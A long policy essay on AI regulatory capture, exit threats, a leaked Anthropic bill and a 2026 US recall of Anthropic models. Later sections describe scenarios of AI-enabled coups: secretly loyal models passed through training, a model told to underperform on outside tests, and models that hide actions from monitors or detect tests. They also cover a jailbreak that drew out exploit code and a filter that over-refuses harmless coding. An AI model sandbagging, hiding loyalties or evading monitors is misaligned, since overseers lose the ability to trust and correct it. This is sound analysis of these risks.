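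It is harder to show that the fear changed a particular rule. Lancieri and colleagues think technology companies used it to get California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto a 2024 bill that would have imposed safeguards on AI developers. That is plausible, but the reason Newsom gave in his veto message was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost even where their uses carried little risk. The next year he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but leaves out the vetoed bill's yearly outside audits. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models weakened it at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. The paper also reports that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep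 the country attractive to technology companies.

### Lobbying, capture and honest concessions

Outsiders can track lobbying by counting the money spent and the meetings held. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Structural power can work without meetings, although companies do lobby to remind officials what they could lose.

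*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying that persuades a regulator to fix a badly drafted clause is therefore not capture.

An honest official can give way to structural power without being captured. If enforcing a rule would deprive patients of a useful diagnostic tool and protect them from very little, softening the rule may be best for the public. But the official may rely on the company's own estimate of that loss, and capture often starts with such reliance.

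Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. They asked which outcomes would count as capture and how the industry was exerting influence, then sorted the answers into 15 mechanisms. Agenda-setting, which means steering the debate toward some problems and away from others or supplying the standards and measurements that regulators adopt, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy aimed at legislators came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and selective control of information in 9. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none more than the older form of capture, in which established firms use strict rules to keep out competitors.

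The counts reflect what these experts noticed and worried about, but they cannot establish which mechanism changed a law. Wei and colleagues interviewed no one from industry who might have disputed the answers. They also left out private threats because they considered them less relevant in the United States. That choice looks doubtful after 2025 reports that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California, and it means the study provides little evidence about threats to withhold a product.

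Birhane and colleagues listed 27 capture mechanisms in five categories, tested the list on 25 news articles, and then applied it to 75 Reuters stories. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms across the 100 articles. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. One would expect these arguments if officials fear falling behind.

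But Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs or what causes it. A count of news stories also depends on what reporters find out and what editors choose to print, so it would miss a clause that an official quietly deleted. One of the two most frequent categories, which Birhane and colleagues call elusion of law, covers alleged violations and contested readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. These disputes concern rules already in force, so they are evidence of disobedience more than of weak drafting. Together the two studies provide good evidence that companies try to shape AI policy in many ways, but much weaker evidence that they succeed.

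### When a threat to leave should work

A small bargaining model can show when a threat to withdraw a product should influence a regulator. All its figures are invented, and amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

Suppose a developer makes a profit of 3.2 in a market, and complying with a new rule would cost it *c*. If it breaks the rule, the regulator enforces the rule with probability *p* = 0.5 and imposes a fine *F* of 1.2. The developer earns 3.2 − *c* if it complies and expects to earn 3.2 − *pF* = 2.6 if it doesn't, so it complies only if *c* is less than the expected fine of 0.6. At *c* = 1.5, it breaks the rule because complying would earn it only 1.7.

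Suppose the regulator can also close the market to a violator, which eliminates the year's profit there. Violating then yields 3.2(1 − *p*) − *pF*, or 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so the developer now complies under the same rule.

| Developer's choice (invented figures, *c* = 1.5, *p* = 0.5) | Fine only | Fine and market closure |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Violate | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

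Leaving is the best choice only if complying and violating would both lose money. Complying loses money when *c* exceeds 3.2. Violating loses money when 4.4*p* exceeds 3.2, which happens when *p* is above about 0.73. If the regulator can only fine, leaving is never best, because even a developer that is certain to be caught keeps 2.0. A company that can safely ignore a rule has no reason to give up its customers to avoid it, so exit threats should be rare under a weak regulator.

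The model sets the value of leaving at zero, which may be wrong for a company that is short of compute. Suppose Anthropic could use the freed chips to earn 1.0 elsewhere, whether it left by choice or because the regulator shut it out. Leaving would then beat complying once *c* exceeded 2.2, and beat violating once *p* exceeded about 0.65. Scarce compute makes the threat to leave more believable, while minimum payments to cloud suppliers make it less believable if the company has no other use for the capacity.

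### What the regulator stands to lose

Suppose the rule brings the public a benefit *b* = 4 and the developer's service is worth *d* = 10 to its users. If the developer leaves, rivals replace a share *s* of that value, so the public loses *d*(1 − *s*). A regulator facing a credible threat to leave should give way if this loss exceeds *b*.

If rivals can replace 80% of the service, the public loses 2 and the regulator should keep the rule. If they can replace only 40%, the public loses 6 and the regulator should soften the rule. With these numbers, the dividing line is 60%. A developer's structural power therefore depends more on its model's lead over the next best one than on how good the model is. By that measure, developers' power may be shrinking. A September 2026 report from Mozilla put the gap between leading closed American models and open-weight competitors at just over four months,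 according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

Developers have more power if they act together. If only one leaves, the others take over its customers, but if all the leading developers threaten to leave over the same clause, *s* falls towards what open-weight models and smaller developers can supply. A law that kept Chinese open-weight models out of the market would lower *s* further, whatever its merits for security.

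In practice, the regulator doesn't know whether the company would leave. If it puts the chance at *q* and expects the rule's benefit either way, because rivals will obey it, keeping the rule is worth *b* − *q* × *d*(1 − *s*). At *s* = 0.4 that is 4 − 6*q*, which is positive if *q* is below two thirds. Even a regulator with a lot to lose should keep the rule if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the company is bluffing.

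The company has much of the information the regulator needs for this estimate. It knows what compliance would cost and what it could earn with the freed chips, and its customers may depend on its account of how easily they could switch. A developer that convinces officials that *c* is 4 when it is really 1.5 gains as much as one whose costs really are that high. This makes the point about control of information, which 9 interviewees mentioned, particularly important, and it is a good reason for agencies to be able to work out these numbers themselves.

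### The published game

Lancieri and colleagues describe a similar contest between governments and technology companies, in three steps and without numerical payoffs. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct inside its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still serving customers in the regulating country. If they evade it, the government tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad. The contest can end with no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal.

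Their example of evasion is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and showed snippets to readers in Europe, where scanning might have infringed copyright. Google arranged its work so that the European rule did not apply, whereas a firm that violates a rule in the model above gambles on escaping a penalty. A developer could try something similar by training a model where a rule does not apply and selling access where it does.

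Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere. In the bargaining model's terms, the government's third step raises *p* or adds market closure. The game also treats large physical assets as hard to move and digital services as easy to move. A frontier developer has both kinds of asset, since its data centres are physical and its weights are digital.

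In the global version of the game, one government can weaken another's rules. A company that moves its operations can share the gains with its new host through jobs and taxes, as Lancieri and colleagues say technology firms did in Ireland, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules light. Governments in the game may choose not to regulate because policing evasion costs too much, but the game does not separately model a government that softens its own rule for fear of losing a product its public would miss. Adding that fear changes the result only when rivals' products are poor substitutes and the threat to withdraw is believable, so the structural power view applies more narrowly than its strongest supporters claim.

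### Companies that ask for binding rules

Several developers now ask for more rules, which would be odd if they were using their position to weaken them. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In June 2025, Dario Amodei had also opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have suited many developers. He called it "too blunt" and proposed a federal transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

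The five principles would restrict Anthropic in ways that no American law does now:

- Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release under a clear procedure.
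- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or use of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

Amodei considered limiting the compute that developers may use for research, but PRIME's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) reports that he preferred conditions tied to safety because they give a company a direct reason to improve its safeguards. According to passages quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even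 if they followed the rules.

These proposals differ from the older form of capture, in which large firms back licensing to keep out small ones. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so a start-up well behind the leaders would be exempt. Anthropic also took on some of the burden without waiting for a law, postponing training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and saying it would try a 14-day waiting period.

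Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, according to CNBC figures quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits'*, so investors did not treat it as bad news. But a single day's price is weak evidence about regulation, especially since the essay also described how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software.

### The draft that leaked

The best evidence that developers choose rules to suit themselves is a bill that Anthropic wrote. The company was circulating it confidentially among a few congressional offices when Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk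 would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department could not block a model by its own order. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and states would lose some of their powers over frontier AI.

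The Decoder reported that only four months earlier, Amodei had called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, citing the aviation regulator as an example, and that Anthropic's published framework had turned his call into a detailed proposal. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson nevertheless said the draft represented the framework's proposals.

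Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill sets standards for evaluators and gives officials broad power to write further rules. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, developers could pay them, and Commerce could never define what counts as a safe model. Hashim grants that the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated research.

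In the bargaining model, procedural clauses like these could change whether a developer complies. With market closure and a compliance cost of 1.5, the developer complies as long as *p*, the chance of enforcement, is above about 0.34. If a harder route through the courts cut *p* from 0.5 to 0.3, violating would yield about 1.9 and complying 1.7. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a company could get the benefit of a weaker rule without asking anyone to change the rule's substance or threatening to leave.

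There is a respectable argument for court review. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" and weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He added that even people who care about safety might limit shutdown and rulemaking powers if they feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked. In June, Washington had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A judge who hears evidence before a model goes offline protects better against such an order than an official acting alone. That would justify court review, but it doesn't explain why the judge should weigh the harm on only one side.

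Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He said that the draft put the company's ideas into legislative form for offices that had asked to see them that way, and that it left out some of what Anthropic would like to become law. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the language on state powers. By the end of November, Amodei was publicly asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict this sequence, with a modest request in private and a larger one once the public was watching. Cimino explained part of the gap differently, saying that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into a bill.

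### Whose interest the proposals serve

Developers ask for quite different things, so they are difficult to describe as one bloc. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five companies as they stood before Amodei's November essay.

| Company | Power to stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a model | Detailed safeguards for independence, including random assignment of assessors |
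| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre; silent on whether it could halt a release | Every state law should require them |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yearly, at first on whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses models, and data centres for training | Tied to the licence |
| Meta | Rejects review before release | Not mentioned |

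Microsoft's entry comes from a 2023 blueprint, so the comparison is uneven. Still, only Anthropic and Microsoft propose letting a public body refuse a release. A legislature that treated all five statements as support for "regulation" could easily, by accident, adopt only the least demanding item from each company's list, which would amount to very little.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Anthropic lead the debate, since it is winning the race it proposes to slow. In a summary of his argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside monitors and bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because supervisors can punish them. That was a fair criticism of the September essay's voluntary monitoring,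 but it applies less to the November principles, which would let the authorities stop a model.

In comments to Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned of a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies were calling for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Both accept that the companies' fears about safety are genuine.

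The waiting period could serve both safety and market share. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed a developer's next model by that long, it would use up half to three quarters of a four-month lead over open-weight competitors. A company that waited alone could lose its position, whereas one that waited with its American rivals would mainly have to worry about China. In the same essay, Amodei asks Congress for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and wants to end remote Chinese access to data centres. Someone might ask for this combination out of concern for safety alone or market share alone.

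A proposal's clauses are therefore a better guide than its backers' motives to whether it would weaken regulation. The most important clauses cover who can stop a model, what they must prove and whether an agency can tighten the standard later. On all three, the draft that Anthropic circulated privately was weaker than what its chief executive has since called for in public. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will be able to see which version the company's lobbyists propose.

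## The view that a leading developer could outgrow the state

A developer with structural power can make a rule damaging to impose, but a government willing to accept the damage can still impose it. Ajeya Cotra, who researches the risks of advanced AI, thinks this could stop being true. In a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, she argues that one company could get so far ahead that the police and the armed forces could neither manage without its AI nor defend themselves against it.

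Cotra expects institutions to need AI to counter AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Models already find so many flaws in important software that developers rely on models to fix them in time. Auditors may need AI to catch fraud that AI commits at high speed, and governments may need it to stop drones that can hunt down anyone. Eventually every military would depend on AI for protection against other militaries' AI.

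This dependence gives no single company much power while several sell equally good models, as they do now. But Cotra thinks automated research could change that. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, a few months' lead will mean far more progress than it does today, and the leading company could soon have AI that no other system can contain.

Such a company could sell its model to the government, which would have no other possible supplier. Cotra writes that if the company had trained the model to put its chief executive's orders above the chain of command, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could instead keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. She calls this plausible but not certain, and says it depends on how fast AI improves.

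Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a less extreme dependence in *The AI Balance of Power*. The laboratories have most of the ability to build new models, and they understand those models better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch a government unprepared. Segal agrees that a company whose AI surpassed people in every field could try to seize power, but he does not assume that anyone will build such AI. He thinks the balance between companies and the state is unsettled, and cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk while Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. The government depended on Anthropic in that case but still punished it.

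### How a lead could become force

Cotra says little about how a company with a better model would gain control of a country. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes several routes in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). All of them require AI far more capable than the models of 2025. Forethought worries about heads of state and generals as well as company executives.

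A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, and soldiers in established democracies usually stay loyal to their institutions. AI could remove the need for their cooperation. A chief executive who has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions could tell them to train the next model to serve customers normally but obey him when it matters. That model could then help train its successor and pass on the secret loyalty, until a version reaches the armed forces through an ordinary contract. Military testers could miss the loyalty, especially if only the developer has the expertise to check for it.

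Researchers had already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought considered the models' deception basic and easy to detect. It also thought that planting a loyalty in a major model without colleagues noticing would be very difficult. According to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* (2026), Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, hid things better than earlier Claude models in several tests, particularly when monitors could not see its reasoning. It still performed poorly in absolute terms on new tests of covert action. These tests measure a model's ability to hide things and are not evidence that anyone has made one secretly loyal.

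Forethought's other main route, exclusive access, does not require the armed forces to use the company's AI. A company has good reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, and even from most of its staff, but its chief executive could demand an exception for himself. He could then give his own projects more computing power and tell the model to do badly on outside tests to hide how capable it was. He could use it to hack into military systems or design weapons that robots would build in secret.

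A mild form of restricted access already exists. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable blocks high-risk requests about hacking and biology, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, as Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) explains. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators could not test the earlier Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. However, Anthropic let three organisations test the new version before release, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

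In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson of Forethought compared a company that built its own weapons to the English longbowmen at Agincourt and to Britain after the Industrial Revolution. In both cases, new technology let a small group overpower a larger one. But the technology helped one state against another, so these are weak precedents for a company overpowering its own government, which can send in the police while the weapons are still being designed.

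### How far ahead the leader is

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, the index put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported scores that also had no single winner.

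| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Leads are also short. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year, but *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, in The Decoder, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A company can overtake its own model, so its lead may last longer than any one model's. Even so, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Cotra cites, starts with the leader's rivals three to nine months behind, a wider gap than these figures suggest. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven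 months behind the closed ones in hacking skills. A government with enough chips could run that model for its own defence without any supplier's permission.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, as Forethought points out, so the real gap between two companies could be wider or narrower than the gap between their public models.

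Suppose one company is always two months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI doubles the pace of research at both, the leader is ahead by four months of progress at the old pace, and if the pace rises tenfold, by twenty months. But the rival still reaches the leader's present level two months later, so the leader would have only a short time to use a large gap in capability unless it could also hold the rival back. Two months might be enough for a devastating cyberattack, but hardly for building factories and an army of drones. Forethought suggests that the leader might hold competitors back by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on them or sabotaging them.

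### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

Developers report that AI already does much of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its staff moving from copying short snippets from chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

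*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects more such reports. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff in a company survey estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. These figures come from the companies themselves, and more code does not necessarily mean faster research. Denar reported an outside estimate by METR that Anthropic's internal models have roughly doubled the company's pace of progress, though the estimate has many uncertainties.

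AI has done less well on a task where METR could measure its contribution directly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This result does not contradict the finding about Anthropic, because a small public benchmark that people have already improved so much may be harder to speed up than a company's own code.

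A company can also work twice as fast without starting the runaway process that Cotra has in mind. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if nobody adds more researchers or computing power. In their model, it happens when

*r* × *e* × *k* > 1.

Here *r* is the return on research effort. They set it at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve it have both been roughly tripling each year. The term *k* measures how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. The last term, *e*, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if *e* is more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

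To estimate *e*, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and assumed that it had all come since early 2025, when coding agents were of little proven use. Claude's index score rose by 16 points over that time, which makes the gain about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain, so on this estimate the loop is not self-sustaining. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

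The result is sensitive to its inputs, however. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The gain per point is also probably rising, so an average since 2025 may understate it. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

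Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April study that found strong evidence in three of four measures that AI progress has sped up, but the study attributed this to reasoning models, not to AI doing research. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also stop a loop of AI improving AI soon after it started. The gains might be confined to tasks whose results a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. That would make hacking a more likely source of private power than new weapons, which somebody has to build and test.

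The measurements are evidence that work has sped up inside companies that are still closely matched. The large gap that Cotra fears is an extrapolation from these measurements, and it depends on a feedback loop that may or may not become strong enough to produce it.

### Whether anyone could stop the company in time

One reply to Cotra is that a company's AI runs in large buildings that the company cannot move. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list ways a government could use this, such as cutting a company off from the power grid, restricting its access to chips or making it use government-controlled data centres. Officials can switch off the power however fast the research is going, as long as they do it before the company has weapons or copies of the model elsewhere. But they have to know that they should, and satellite photographs of a data centre's cooling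 equipment don't show what the model inside has learned to do. Switching the model off would also disable any government agencies that depend on it.

Employees could warn officials or refuse to take part. Developers still need their researchers, which gives those researchers leverage against an executive or a government that seizes the company. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading laboratory's workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years, and that the vast majority will be AI. Even if the human staff kept their jobs, this check would fail if they stopped understanding what the AI was doing or lost access to the most capable version. A warning also has to reach someone early enough for them to act on it.

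Some insiders have spoken publicly about the risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement in 2026 with support from the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. He warned of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. He also said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

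Close rivals help if the government can switch to them, which requires buying from several companies before it needs to switch. Cotra considers keeping several developers level, but thinks that would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time to make its models safe. Officials would also have to know how good the companies' unreleased models were, since a rival whose public models were close to the leader's could still have much weaker unreleased ones.

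A government could also act before the gap opens, as Ben Thompson expects a threatened state to do. The June 2026 order shows how abruptly officials can intervene, but it covered models that Anthropic had announced. Officials may not know that an unreleased model exists, and cutting off customers does not by itself stop a company's own researchers from using it.

Officials will see many new models and have time to learn from their mistakes if research speeds up over several years. If the speedup takes only a few weeks, they may still be studying the last model when the next one is running. The replies are therefore strong if the change is gradual, but much weaker if it is sudden and the company keeps it secret.

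### Selling the best model and making it obey the law

Cotra proposes two rules that would make the outcome depend less on officials reacting in time. The first would require a company to offer for sale any model it uses internally. Rivals could then use the same model in their own research, and the government could use it for defence, so the company would have no secret advantage in capability.

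A developer required to sell its models to anyone would still have an advantage in computing power, because it could run far more copies than its customers could afford. The requirement would also conflict with restrictions that exist for good reasons, since criminals could buy Mythos 5.2 and use it to find security flaws. Forethought suggests a narrower form of sharing, in which a company would give the public general reasoning and planning abilities where that is safe. Where it isn't, the company would give them to many of its own staff, outside auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government.

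Selling models widely would do nothing about secret loyalties and could spread them to more customers. To address this danger, Cotra's second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to set up internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. Forethought supports a similar rule but notes that laws can be ambiguous, especially in a constitutional crisis when officials disagree about who has authority. It adds that planting a secret loyalty may not itself be illegal, so the rules would have to forbid it separately.

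Cotra says that both rules need a third party to verify that companies comply. Customers cannot tell whether the model on sale is the best one the company has. Testers cannot be sure that a well-behaved model has no hidden loyalty, since it might behave well only because it detects signs of a test. An auditor who could examine only the finished model would have to rely on the company's account of how it was made. Forethought would therefore give auditors access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code with a record of every change to it.

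## The view that governments are the ones who step outside the law

No AI developer has yet become too powerful for the US government to control. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in June his Commerce Department got the company's two newest models off the market within hours. Some lawyers and policy writers see a different danger in these events, which is that a government can force a company to give in through an unpublished letter, a phone call or retaliation, none of which they count as regulation.

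### From release to recall

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to work voluntarily with the government before releasing frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a clause saying that nothing in that part of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. According to *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave officials a preview of its next model and worked with them to reduce the model's risks.

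On 9 June the company released a filtered version of the model to the public as Fable 5 and a less restricted version to vetted organisations as Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable to point out security flaws in software despite the filters. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

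Dario Amodei spoke to senior officials several times and argued that Amazon had found a narrow gap, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

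Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In a memorandum signed a week before the letter, Trump had insisted that no company should be able to switch off AI that American forces depend on. Just Security points out that Washington had now made Anthropic switch off AI that America's allies depended on.

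### What the two sides say happened

The order was almost certainly written, although Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, a law firm's commentary, claims that Anthropic received only verbal notice. Anthropic described the letter on the day it arrived, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later referred to it in public. The commentary may have confused the order with the evidence for it, since Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the suspected bypass only verbally.

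Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the company refused when the administration asked it to repair the flaw or pull the model. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously mentioned a threat to national security. These accounts could both be accurate if the request and the deadline came in the same round of calls, in which case the refusal would have been Anthropic arguing during those 90 minutes.

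The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass, or jailbreak, was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. It added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

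These are Anthropic's own tests and account of CAISI's opinion, but they are specific enough for the government to refute and have some outside support. According to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, at least one security researcher who saw Amazon's work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". A single source offers another explanation for the order, that officials believed a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

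### The terms of the return

A first round of talks ended without lifting the controls, according to Wired reporting cited in The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks what evidence the department had, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and who would decide to restore access and by what criteria.

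That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg News, which saw the letter. So Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, for a set of American organisations, while Fable, the filtered version, stayed offline. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

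Lutnick's public notice of withdrawal, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, refers to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. That is a reason, but it does not tell anyone the terms. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments in exchange. The company's announcement lists four:

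- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary standard for the industry.

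Anthropic describes these promises as a mixture of existing cooperation and new proposals, and does not call them conditions. It had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents which promises the government required, or what would happen if Anthropic broke one.

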